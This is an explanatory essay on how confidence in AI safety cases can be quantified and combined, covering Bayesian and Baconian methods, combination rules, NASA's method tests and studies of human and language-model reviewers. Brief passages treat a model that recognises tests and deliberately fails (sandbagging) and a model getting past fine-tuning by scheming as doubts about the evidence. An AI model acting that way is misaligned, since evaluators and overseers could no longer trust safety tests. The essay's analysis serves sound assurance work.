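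Bloomfield and Rushby derive the general rule that, once assessors have accepted one piece of evidence, the most valuable addition is a result that would be surprising given the first piece alone but unsurprising if the claim is also true. After many successful tests, another success would be unsurprising either way, so they recommend a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the program's code. For an AI model, testers might follow a set of automated tasks with a trial in which human experts work with the model for weeks. The ratio depends on whether the two methods could go wrong for the same reason, which can happen even when different organisations carry them out.

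Adding a second argument for a claim does not always increase confidence in it, according to work by Littlewood and Wright cited in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012). In theory, it could even reduce confidence, for example if the second argument cast doubt on something that the first relied on.

### Trials without a failure

Testers can sometimes calculate P(E | not C) instead of estimating it. Suppose the claim is that a safeguard fails on fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous requests, and testers observe no failures in n independent trials representative of real use. If the failure rate were exactly one in 1,000, the probability of observing no failures would be 0.999ⁿ, which is 30 percent for about 1,200 trials and 5 percent for about 3,000. So 1,200 trials without a failure support the claim with 70 percent statistical confidence, and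 3,000 with 95 percent.

Statistical confidence of 95 percent after 3,000 clean trials means that a safeguard with a failure rate of one in 1,000 or worse would pass them all at most 5 percent of the time. Unlike the 0.70 and 0.95 used for medium and high, this percentage does not take into account how plausible the claim was beforehand. To turn it into a degree of belief, suppose for simplicity that the safeguard either never fails or fails once in 1,000 requests. Then 3,000 clean trials have a likelihood ratio of about 20, which should move an assessor from 0.70 to 0.98, but a sceptic from 0.10 to 0.69, which is roughly medium. On the same assumption, moving from 0.70 to 0.95 takes about 2,100 clean trials.

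That assumption is generous, because a safeguard that fails once in 2,000 requests also satisfies the claim but has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If we compare that rate with one in 1,000, the ratio drops to about 4.5, and an assessor who started at 0.70 reaches only 0.91.

Testing alone is an impractical way to show that failures are very rare. Bloomfield and Rushby note that if a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours is only about 50 percent. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, the usual figure for catastrophic faults in airliners, would take around 115,000 years of testing. Aircraft engineers need far less testing because they already have good reasons to believe that the software has few or no critical faults. If they are 95 percent confident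 of this before testing, n hours without failure are enough to predict about 10n more.

The reduction in testing is similar at lower levels of reliability. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, early nuclear regulators seem to have presumed that protection systems were faulty, and typically required tests to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. If the regulators had accepted 90 percent confidence that a system was free of dangerous faults, tests for a rate below one in 100 would have led to the same overall probability of failure. At 95 percent statistical confidence, that means about 300 failure-free trials instead of 3,000. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the calculation is simplified. They also point out that machine-learning systems lack the structure and design that could justify such confidence before testing, so AI developers may find it hard to claim the same reduction.

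All of these figures assume that the trials are independent and representative. If 3,000 trials consist of 30 prompts, each reworded 100 times, and every rewording gets the same response as the original, they are worth only 30 trials. Thirty trials without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one in ten. Gaps in coverage are worse, because running more trials does not reduce them. If 1 percent of real requests are in a language the testers left out, and the safeguard fails on a tenth of those, the overall failure rate is at least one in 1,000, so the claim is false even if the safeguard passes every test.

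A model that can tell when it is being tested creates a similar limit. Suppose assessors think that if the model were dangerous, there would be a 20 percent chance that it would recognise every test and deliberately fail (the sandbagging that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues warned about). P(E | not C) is then at least 0.20, so the likelihood ratio is at most 5. Confidence that starts at 0.70 can rise to at most 0.92, however many trials the testers run. To reach 0.95, they would first need a different kind of evidence to bring that 20 percent below about 12 percent.

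### Counting the doubts that remain

*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt". Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, reject the view that confidence is the probability that a claim is true. Their approach, eliminative argumentation, goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 establishing a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. Assessors list a claim's defeaters, or reasons to doubt it, and try to eliminate them. If they eliminate i of n defeaters, their confidence is i|n, a "Baconian probability" read as "i out of n".

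In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein apply this to the claim that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. An expert review found no ambiguities, and logs from user trials showed no errors. They identify six specific doubts, including whether the experts reviewed the current design, whether the logs were accurate and whether there were enough trials. Four have been resolved. The users and the trial conditions may still have been atypical, which leaves two doubts, so confidence in the claim is 4|6.

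Goodenough and colleagues insist that the notation is not a fraction, so this does not mean 67 percent. They do not reduce two out of four to one out of two, because that would hide how many doubts the assessors had considered and how many were left. An ordinary probability of zero means that the claim is false, whereas 0|4 means only that nobody has eliminated any doubts yet. An assessor who writes 0.5 could have no evidence or plenty of evidence on both sides, and the Baconian notation distinguishes these two situations.

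The Baconian and Bayesian schools largely agree on what counts as useful evidence. Goodenough and colleagues call a successful test "by itself, meaningless", because its value depends on which doubt it removes. In the Baconian approach, a test that removes no doubt leaves confidence unchanged, as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 does in the Bayesian approach.

The approach works less well for "medium". Nobody could say whether 4|6 is medium without knowing how serious the two open doubts are, and the notation counts all doubts equally. It can also give a higher score to an author who thinks of fewer doubts. If a careful reviewer of the keypad thinks of four more, confidence goes from 4|6 to 4|10, though the device and the evidence have not changed. A careless author who had thought of only the first four would report 4|4, or total confidence. Goodenough and colleagues accept that assessors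 can always think of more doubts, and say that the total matters less than the doubts that remain. A developer could still define medium by naming the open doubts, for example "medium until trials with typical users in typical conditions". This gives a precise condition for an upgrade, much like GRADE's, but does not show how far confidence is from high.

### Indefeasibility

Assurance 2.0 also requires a search for defeaters, but sets a stricter standard for when that search is finished. The case must be indefeasible, which means that the assessors have considered every credible objection so thoroughly that they expect no new information to change the decision. Rushby explains the idea with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier.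 In an assurance case, Rushby would fault her for not considering that the clock might be broken. Similarly, a developer who correctly concludes that a model is harmless is right only by luck if the tests would have come out clean for a harmful model too.

Indefeasibility is a yes-or-no standard, so it has no medium grade. Rushby wants assessors to accept a claim as a "settled fact" once the weight of the evidence passes a threshold, after which all accepted claims count equally in the logic. Medium grades can appear only when Bloomfield and Rushby add probabilities afterwards. In one example, they multiply 90 percent confidence in the claims about individual hazards by 85 percent confidence that the list of hazards is complete. This gives 76.5 percent confidence that the system is safe, which they consider an appropriate value.

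A claim with nearly a one-in-four chance of being false seems unlikely to be one that no new information would overturn. The two standards are easier to reconcile if the acceptable amount of doubt depends on how critical the claim is. A medium grade could then be enough for a minor claim, but a medium grade for a claim about catastrophic misuse would mean the case was unfinished.

Named doubts and likelihood ratios work better together than separately, because each open doubt is a way the evidence could have appeared even if the claim were false. Suppose assessors start at 0.70 confidence and see a clean set of test results. They judge that a dangerous model would have had a 33 percent chance of producing those results: 15 percent because of weak prompts, 10 percent because of sandbagging and 8 percent because the tasks left out a route to harm. If a harmless model would always pass, the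 likelihood ratio is about 3 and confidence rises to 0.88. Removing any two of the three doubts gives the same Baconian score, 2|3, but the resulting confidence depends on which two are removed. If the testers deal with the prompts and the sandbagging, the chance falls to 8 percent and confidence reaches 0.97. If they deal with the sandbagging and the missing route, the chance falls only to 15 percent and confidence reaches 0.94, just short of high.

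## How grades for separate strands combine into an overall grade

In the novice example, the test results had a high grade, while the threat list and the match between tests and deployment were both medium. Suppose the developer has since raised the threat list to high, so an executive deciding on a release now has two highs and a medium. How confident the executive should be in the top claim depends on how the strands relate. If the claim requires all three, overall confidence is lower than the lowest grade. If the three are separate arguments for the claim, overall confidence can be higher than the highest grade.

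Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended the same two simple calculations for every argument. In December 2025 they replaced these with a set of rules, one for each way that strands can relate to each other. Assessors apply the rules step by step from the evidence up to the top claim.

### Strands that must all hold

The probability that two strands, A and B, are both true follows from the chain rule:

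P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Here P(B | A) is the confidence in B of someone who knows that A is true. If A has no bearing on B, this equals the confidence in B, and the rule becomes a **product of confidences**. For the developer's three strands, the product is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.63. Upgrading the medium strand to high would raise it to about 0.86, while making one of the high strands certain would raise it only to about 0.67.

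Even three high grades do not make a high overall. Reaching 0.95 with three independent strands takes about 0.983 for each.

The strands may not be independent, since one team with one set of blind spots could have produced them all. A cautious rule for this situation uses doubt, which is 1 minus confidence. The argument fails if at least one strand is false, and the probability of that cannot exceed the separate doubts added together:

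doubt in parent claim ≤ doubt(A) + doubt(B) + doubt(C)

This **sum of doubts** is exact if no two strands can be false together. Otherwise it overstates the doubt, because it counts joint failures more than once. The developer's doubts add up to 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.40, so confidence that all three strands are true is at least 0.60. It is at most 0.70, the confidence in the weakest strand, because all three can be true only if that one is.

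These two limits, called Fréchet bounds, hold however the strands depend on each other. After the upgrade, the range is 0.85 to 0.95, which is so narrow that the developer hardly needs to work out the dependence. In the original example, with two medium strands and a high one, the range was much wider, from 0.35 to 0.70.

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to their example of a developer who claims it can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim has three strands: detecting the attack, revising the safety case and removing the model. Each strand has its own evidence and sideclaim, and a further sideclaim connects all three strands to the parent claim, making seven components. With illustrative inputs, the product rule gave a confidence of about 0.2 and the sum of doubts gave zero.

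Barrett and colleagues then calculated what it would take to reach 95 percent confidence overall. If the seven components share the 5 percent of doubt equally, each can have only about 0.7 percent and so needs a confidence of about 99.3 percent. The product rule gives almost the same answer. Seven components at 95 percent, each a high grade, multiply to only 70 percent, a medium grade. They expect 99.3 percent to be extremely hard to reach for judgments about future events. The seven components were also only a small fragment of a much larger case.

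Bloomfield and Rushby re-examined the example and found that the product rule was exactly right for it. The revision strand concerns what happens after someone detects an attack, and the removal strand concerns what happens after the safety claim has become false. Their estimates are therefore already conditional on the earlier steps, as the chain rule requires, and the overall confidence is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 0.22. This is low because the example assumes only a 48 percent chance that the developer detects the attack in time, not because the formula is pessimistic.

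Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, because both give very low figures at the top of a large case and take little account of how the argument works. Barrett and colleagues add that every new claim with any doubt attached lowers the total, so a more thorough case tends to score worse. This is a good reason not to rank two cases by their totals, but a weaker objection to the arithmetic, because writing down an assumption the argument already relied on only counts an existing doubt that the earlier, higher figure left out.

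Small residual doubts add up in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby remark that ten minor warnings from an automated code checker might be acceptable but a hundred would not be. If each warning carries a 0.1 percent chance of a serious problem, ten of them add at most 1 percent to the doubt. A hundred could add 10 percent, which is twice the total doubt a high grade allows.

### Separate strands for the same claim

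Sometimes two strands each support the whole claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, which is leftover code that should never run but that a fault might activate. One strand is testing, and the other is static analysis, which examines the code without running it.

They picture all the ways the claim could be false as an area on a page. Testing rules out part of the area, static analysis rules out another part, and confidence in the claim is the total area that at least one of them rules out:

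confidence in parent claim = conf(A) + conf(B) − overlap

If the two methods fail independently, static analysis rules out the same share of what testing covers as of everything else. The overlap is then conf(A) × conf(B), and the formula simplifies to a **product of doubts**:

doubt in parent claim = doubt(A) × doubt(B)

Two independent strands at 0.70 leave a doubt of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so confidence is 0.91. A third independent strand at 0.70 raises it to 0.97, so three medium strands can combine into a high grade. If the strands overlap completely, the extra ones rule out nothing new and confidence stays at 0.70.

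When nobody knows how far the strands overlap, the Fréchet lower bound on the combined confidence is the confidence in the strongest strand. The upper bound is the sum of the confidences, or 1 if the sum is larger. For two strands at 0.70, the range is 0.70 to 1. Dependence matters much more here than it did for the developer's three necessary strands, where it made little difference.

A partial overlap between the strands' weaknesses can greatly limit overall confidence. Suppose each strand has a confidence of 0.70, and the doubt about each includes a 10 percent chance that a shared flaw, such as sandbagging by the model, makes them all worthless. If the rest of the doubt is independent, two strands give 0.86 and three give 0.89, and no number of strands can take confidence above 0.90.

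Multiplying the doubts also credits the strands with all of the 0.70, including any confidence the assessor already had. Bayes' rule uses likelihood ratios to separate that prior confidence from what each strand adds. If an assessor starts at even odds and each strand alone would raise confidence to 0.70, two independent strands together raise it to 0.84 and three to 0.93, just short of high. If the assessor was already at 0.70 and no strand changes that, the combined grade should also be 0.70. This is another reason to record the earlier grade along with the new one.

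In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, adding a second strand of evidence lowers the calculated confidence. Confidence is 95 percent from testing and 90 percent from static analysis, so the product of the doubts is 0.5 percent and combined confidence is 99.5 percent. They then multiply by 90 percent, their confidence in the sideclaim that the two strands are diverse and independent enough, and get 89.5 percent. This is less than the 95 percent from testing alone, so a safety case author could raise the calculated confidence by deleting the static analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity "adds little" when confidence in the sideclaim is low, which understates the loss in this example.

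The cause is the final multiplication, which gives the parent claim no support at all if the sideclaim is false. That is reasonable for a sideclaim such as the completeness of a threat list, because without it the argument collapses. But if testing and static analysis turn out to share a weakness, the testing is still there, and by the Fréchet lower bound it still supports the claim at 95 percent. Weighting the two possibilities gives:

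(0.90 × 0.995) + (0.10 × 0.95) = 0.99

This assumes that learning about the shared weakness would not reduce confidence in the testing. Even if it did, the second strand would still help unless the reduction were large.

### When favourable evidence lowers confidence

Safety engineers call an argument with several such strands "multi-legged". Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, modelled an idealised two-legged argument that combined testing with formal verification, a mathematical proof about the software. In their model, adding a favourable second leg could reduce confidence. Multiplying the doubts cannot produce this result, because each new strand can then only reduce doubt.

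An invented AI example shows how a shared weakness can cause such a drop in confidence. An assessor is 70 percent confident that a model is harmless. The same automated grader marks two sets of tasks, and it has a 10 percent chance of being broken, in which case it marks every attempt as a failure. If the grader works, a harmless model is certain to fail every task in the first set, while a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of doing so. The grader marks every task in the first set as failed, and the assessor's confidence rises to 92 percent.

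The second set includes easy tasks. If the grader works, a harmless model has a 20 percent chance of failing all of them, and a dangerous model has a 5 percent chance. The grader again reports complete failure. On its own, this result would raise confidence from 0.70 to 0.82, but after the first result it lowers confidence from 0.92 to 0.86. Complete failure on easy tasks raises the probability that the grader is broken from 13 to 44 percent, and a broken grader would also explain the first result.

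### Strands that cover different hazards

In many cases each strand deals with its own hazard, component or operating condition. For these, Bloomfield and Rushby use a **weighted sum**:

confidence in parent claim = weight₁ × conf₁ + weight₂ × conf₂ + weight₃ × conf₃

Each strand's weight is the share of the total risk that it covers. The strands must cover all the risk without overlapping. In one example, 60 percent of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30 percent from another alone, and 10 percent from everything else, including both hazards at once. With confidences of 90, 95 and 80 percent in the respective strands, the weighted sum is 90.5 percent. Multiplying this by the 99 percent confidence that the division of risk is sound gives 89.6 percent.

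The rule comes from the law of total probability, which applies when exactly one of the listed possibilities will occur. It therefore suits a claim that the system will handle the next dangerous situation, whichever kind that turns out to be. But a claim that the developer has dealt with every hazard requires all three strands to be true. For that claim, the same three confidences give an overall confidence of 65 to 80 percent, or 68 percent if the strands are independent. "The system is safe" could mean either claim, so the author has to specify which one before choosing a rule.

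Bloomfield and Rushby also apply their rules to three strands with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| How the strands relate | Rule | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | At least 0.55 |
| All must hold, independent | Product of confidences | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | Chain rule, with 0.89 and 0.95 for the later strands, given the earlier ones | 0.76 |
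| Each covers an equal share of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
| They cover 50, 30 and 20 percent of the risk | Weighted sum | 0.865 |
| All support the same claim, with complete overlap | Strongest strand | 0.90 |
| All support the same claim, independently | Product of doubts | 0.997 |

The results range from little better than a coin toss to near certainty, depending on the combination rule. A reviewer cannot tell from the strand grades alone whether the overall grade is reasonable, so the author needs to state and defend the rule chosen at each step.

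### NASA's tests of twelve methods

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory, and one used a weighted average. They first tried to reproduce each method's published example, then changed some details and looked for an implausible result. Where possible, they kept the original rules and weights so that nobody could blame a bad result on unfair settings.

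The researchers found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. They could not test the other three, because two had no worked example they could reproduce and the example for the third was unsuitable for making variations.

Six methods allowed good evidence about some claims to hide missing or adverse evidence about others. One of these, by Ayoub and colleagues, averages over hazards. Graydon and Holloway's version has 21 hazards, and the proof that one has been eliminated is worthless because someone entered the wrong premises into the proof software. The argument's overall score falls only from 0.801 to 0.765, still enough for acceptance.

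Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors using their method check the logic and resolve objections before calculating confidence, and would reject a claim with such poor support at that stage. These checks would catch worthless evidence but not medium evidence. If twenty strands have a confidence of 0.95 and one has 0.70, the average is 0.94, so the medium strand barely affects the result. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their rules are not very sensitive to one weak strand among many. A reader would have to check the separate figures to notice it.

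With three methods, the result depended on how the analysts divided up the hazards. Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the 21 hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079. The 0.079 seems to come from dividing the total for the three remaining hazards by 21 instead of by 3. The correct average is 0.555, which is still a large drop.

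Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a simpler version, in which two strands at 95 and 50 percent average 72.5 percent. Splitting the stronger strand into ten, each at 95 percent, raises the average to 90.9 percent. They call this contrived, since hazards usually divide naturally and a tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole campaign. But a single proof can support ten small claims as well as one large one. Their own weights provide a better answer, because if the stronger strand covers half of the risk, each of its ten pieces covers a twentieth, and the result stays at 72.5 percent. The rise comes from equal weights, which were the only ones used in the published examples that gave weights for hazards.

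Cyra and Górski's method had the opposite fault. Graydon and Holloway applied it to 20 hazards. The assessors were certain that the developer had dealt with four of them, had very high confidence about thirteen, and had high confidence about three, yet the method gave very low confidence in the safety of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the criticism, and say that results like this are why they gave up the product rule for general use. The result is more reasonable than it looks, because "very high" stands for only 0.8 on Cyra and Górski's evenly spaced scale, and thirteen strands at 0.8 multiply to about 0.05. If one neglected hazard makes the system unsafe, that much doubt about each hazard justifies very low confidence in the system.

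Other problems were specific to one method. A method from the SERENE project modelled the frequency and severity of failures separately, and it could not distinguish two systems whose risks differed by a factor of 100,000. In a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues, confidence in safety was 90.0 percent when assessors were almost sure that the list of hazards was complete, and still 86.4 percent when they were almost sure that it was incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby have a convincing reply to this example. They multiply by confidence in the completeness of the list, so with the same inputs the figure would fall from 89.9 percent to about 0.1 percent, and their logical check would already have rejected the argument.

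Graydon and Holloway conclude that there is "no plausible justification" for using any of the twelve methods to decide whether to deploy a critical system unless strong, direct evidence shows that the results are trustworthy. They found almost no such evidence. Only two of the methods came with any empirical assessment. One was an experiment with 31 master's students, and the other was a survey of 21 safety experts. They suggest three things to find out about any method:

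- whether different people get similar results from the same argument
- whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar results
- whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents

Bloomfield and Rushby's replies address particular counterexamples but report no tests of this kind for their own rules. Until someone runs such tests, it is safer to use the rules to find weak strands and compare options than to decide on a release.

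### Dempster–Shafer theory and Bayesian networks

Dempster–Shafer theory is the theory of evidence behind Cyra and Górski's scale, with its separate measures of belief, disbelief and what is still undecided. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, use a simplified version without disbelief. For two alternative strands, B and C, that support claim A, their formula is:

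conf(A) = p × conf(B) + q × conf(C) − p × q × conf(B) × conf(C)

Here p is the confidence in the step from B to A, and q is the confidence in the step from C to A. If both steps are certain, the formula is the same as the product of doubts. If p is 0.8, confidence of 0.70 in B contributes only 0.56 (0.8 × 0.70).

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to a whole argument. It uses subjective logic, which also works with belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and assigns a mathematical operation to every link. One operation combines strands that must all hold, another combines alternative routes to a claim, and a third pools the observations underlying independent evidence about a single claim. In the paper's worked example, complete belief in all the evidence gives a belief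 of only 0.86 in the top claim, because every inference adds 5 percent uncertainty.

The result also depends on the operation used. Two strands, each with a belief of 0.70 and no disbelief, give a combined belief of 0.91 as alternative routes but 0.82 as pooled evidence. Herd and colleagues offer an averaging operation for dependent evidence. Several of their other operations assume independence, which they say often fails in practice, for example when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model. They leave a systematic treatment of dependence to future work.

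Bayesian networks can represent such dependence. For the broken grader, an analyst would draw arrows from the grader's condition to both sets of results and estimate a probability for each combination. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend these networks for steps with complicated dependencies. They warn against generating a network automatically from the argument, because the argument does not record which strands share a weakness, so someone has to work that out. Building a network can also take a lot of work. Graydon and Holloway note that the method by Zhao and colleagues needs nine input probabilities and a further table for every reasoning step, and that a full argument might have thousands of steps.

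### When one medium strand caps the whole case

A reviewer who has only the labels can still check, for each strand, whether the rest of the argument would support the top claim if that strand were false. If it would not, the overall grade can be no higher than that strand's grade. For example, an inability argument whose threat list is graded medium cannot be graded above medium, however good its test results are.

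The lowest strand grade is a ceiling on the overall grade, and the correct overall grade is often lower. With two highs and a medium, confidence is between 0.60 and 0.70, so "medium" is at best slightly too high. With two mediums and a high, confidence could be as low as 0.35, and reporting "medium" would be misleading. Even when every strand is graded high, the overall grade may not be, as Barrett and colleagues' seven components show. To report high confidence in a whole case, a developer needs a stricter threshold for each necessary strand than for the top claim.

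The top claim might be true even if a necessary strand is false. For example, the threat list could omit a route, but the model might be no help on that route. If assessors thought the top claim had an even chance of being true when a necessary strand is false, the developer's 0.63 would rise to 0.82. To count this possibility toward its confidence in the top claim, the developer should support it with a separate strand, such as a trial in which outside experts look for routes without using the list.

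A medium strand does not limit the overall grade if the rest of the argument would support the claim without it. Adding a medium strand to a separate strand at 0.95 normally leaves confidence at 0.95 or higher, unless the new evidence casts doubt on the old. Three independent medium strands can together justify a high grade, but only after someone has looked for weaknesses they share. Until then, the Fréchet bound guarantees only the grade of the strongest strand.

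When strands cover different hazards, the effect of a medium grade depends on that strand's share of the risk. Even if every other strand is certain, a strand at 0.70 brings the weighted sum below 0.95 once it covers more than a sixth of the risk. This weighting applies only to claims about how the system will handle the next dangerous situation. If the claim is that the model opens no route to a mass-casualty attack, a medium grade on any route means the overall grade can be no higher than medium, however small that route's share of the risk, because a single open route makes the claim false.

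## Studies of how people and language models judge confidence

Every rule for combining grades starts from the grades an assessor has given each strand. If two competent assessors would grade the same strand differently, the overall result depends on who did the grading. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) report in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* that there are relatively few empirical studies of assurance cases, partly because companies keep real cases confidential. Much of the evidence therefore comes from interviews.

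### What practitioners do

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems, in industries including cars, aviation, defence and nuclear power. The interviewees averaged 16 years' experience in assurance. The interviewer asked how they had assessed their confidence in a case, whether they had used a quantitative method on a real project, what they did with the results, and what the obstacles were.

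All 19 had used peer or independent review. Twelve had searched for defeaters, and nine had used checklists based on standards or their company's experience. Five had gone through the argument step by step to check whether the premises justified each conclusion. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system, although another 13 knew of such methods.

Thirteen participants had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, and one had a positive opinion. Some did not trust the results, and Graydon and Holloway's tests support that worry. Others did not know how to turn their knowledge into input numbers, or how they would defend a figure like 86 percent to a regulator. The amount of work was another concern. An industrial case can have about 500 nodes, and one recent method based on Dempster–Shafer theory needs three or four numbers for each, or at least 1,500 in total.

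Ten participants said the results were hard to interpret. For example, if a calculation gives 0.82, it is unclear whether that is high confidence, or whether 0.87 would be enough to deploy the system. Nine complained that assessments were subjective, a complaint that applies to verbal grades as much as to numbers.

One participant thought that colleagues relied too much on review. Fourteen participants had used the results of confidence assessments to communicate with managers and other interested parties, but only six had used them in deciding whether to deploy a system. Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for the wider profession. The interviews also cannot show which methods give correct grades.

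*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) is a study of nine people, including two assessors from a US federal certifying agency. The researchers interviewed each person for 45 to 60 minutes about the benefits and challenges of assurance cases, then had them rate the importance of each benefit and challenge on a five-point scale. They did not investigate methods for assessing confidence. "Uncertainty, trust, confidence" ranked fifth of seven challenges, behind more practical matters such as the size of the cases and keeping them up to date. Manufacturers' freedom to choose their own arguments ranked sixth, and some participants thought this freedom could let in confirmation bias and conflicts of interest. Seven of the nine recommended a stronger analysis process with a wider range of people, including external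 reviewers.

### Do reviewers find the same flaws?

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues provide some direct evidence about reviewers in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Two of them separately read three real safety cases, in whole or in part, and marked every piece of faulty reasoning they noticed. They then compared notes and agreed on which of the marked passages were fallacies.

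| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vertical gaps between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Underground store for radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Air traffic management across Europe | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The overlap in the first case is small partly because of how the problems were counted. The argument repeated one faulty inference many times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. But even if we count that inference once, 15 distinct problems remain, and the reviewers had at most two of them in common. For example, each noticed two ambiguous passages, but not the same two. They did agree that the waste case was the most convincing of the three, so reviewers can share an overall impression and still disagree widely about what is wrong.

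The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many flaws both reviewers missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, applies the same formula to lists of defeaters:

estimated total = (number on first list × number on second list) / number on both

The formula gives 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 fallacies for the European air traffic case, six more than the two reviewers found between them. It assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Both reviewers tend to notice the obvious flaws, so the true total could be higher. Bloomfield applied the formula to defeaters that ChatGPT and Gemini had suggested for one project, and called the results "not meaningful" except as a hint of what might be possible. The models missed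 the defeater he considered most important, although they identified its general class.

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of language models as reviewers in *LLMs as Judges*. They gave four assurance cases to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are all old models now. Each model rated each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed) on four criteria, such as whether the premises were enough to support the conclusions. They used three prompt styles and ran each five times, producing 960 reviews.

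The models' average ratings were fairly close, between 2.5 and 3.75, but their individual ratings hardly agreed. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Its values ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine of the twelve were below zero. Fleiss' kappa can understate agreement on a graded scale, because it treats a 3 and a 4 as being as far apart as a 1 and a 5. Even so, a developer who consulted only one of these models could have received a different rating by consulting another model.

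Two of the cases contained known structural errors, including duplicate labels and claims with no support. DeepSeek-R1 correctly noted that one case gave no evidence that a pain-relief pump would not deliver too much of the drug. But the models sometimes overlooked duplicates or criticised parts of the argument that did not exist. Yu and colleagues had no agreed set of correct answers, so they could not calculate what share of the flaws the models caught. A single co-author judged the quality of all the reviews. They conclude that human reviewers are still needed, and report that *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a NASA review of earlier work, similarly found that more research was needed.

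A better test would be to plant flaws in otherwise sound arguments and count how many the reviewers find. Greenwell and colleagues announced similar controlled trials, in which students and engineers would mark arguments as sound or fallacious, with or without a list of common fallacies. The outcome of these trials is unclear.

It is also unclear how much an argument's form influences its reviewers. Bloomfield asks "Why did I prefer the 'worse' safety report?" but offers no data. Bloomfield also warns that language models can be articulate and persuasive. An experiment could show the same evidence to some reviewers as a diagram and to others as prose, then compare their grades.

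### A panel of language models

Some strands depend on predictions, such as whether executives would really take a profitable model offline in an emergency. Barrett and colleagues estimated probabilities for such matters with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. Language models took the place of the experts:

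1. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each received one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst.
2. Each copy read a description of the possible event and estimated its probability.
3. If the standard deviation of the estimates was below 10 percentage points, the exercise ended.
4. Otherwise the copies saw the group's statistics and the individual responses, and estimated again, for up to five rounds.
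5. The final figure was a weighted average, in which the copies that changed their estimates least between rounds counted most.

Barrett and colleagues validated the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions were posted after the model's training data ended, and their outcomes were known. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened, even though the humans could use news from after the model's cutoff.

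Calibration is one part of accuracy. If 40 percent of the events happened, a forecaster who answered "40 percent" every time would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell likely events from unlikely ones. The panel did tend to give less extreme probabilities than the humans. The questions were also about world events, and success at forecasting those may not transfer to judging claims about an AI developer's tests or emergency procedures.

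Barrett and colleagues then ran the panel ten times on eight defeaters from a template for a cyber safety case. The panel estimated a 67 percent probability that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down, and a 19 percent probability that a model would get past fine-tuning by scheming. The other six estimates were between 62 and 73 percent. The standard deviations across runs were 4 to 7 percentage points, which Barrett and colleagues consider consistent.

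Reproducible estimates are useful because an outsider can rerun the procedure and check that the developer has not picked a convenient number, but they can still be wrong. Suppose every copy overestimates a probability by 20 points because of something in its training data, and the copies also differ randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaging 50 copies reduces the random error to about 1.4 points but leaves the shared error at 20. The weighting in step 5 does not reduce the shared error, because it gives more weight to steady copies whether or not they are right.

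The estimates could not be checked for accuracy because the defeaters had no known outcomes. Seven quite different doubts also received probabilities within 11 points of each other, so the panel may have been giving much the same "probably" to each. GPT-4o-mini is several generations old, and a current model might do much better, but it too would need testing on safety claims that were later shown to be true or false.

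### Confirmation bias in authors

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to interpret evidence as supporting those beliefs. Barrett and colleagues expect it in safety cases because developers write them to show that their own systems are safe. For example, a developer might test for a dangerous ability with unusually hard tasks, then take the model's failures as reassurance.

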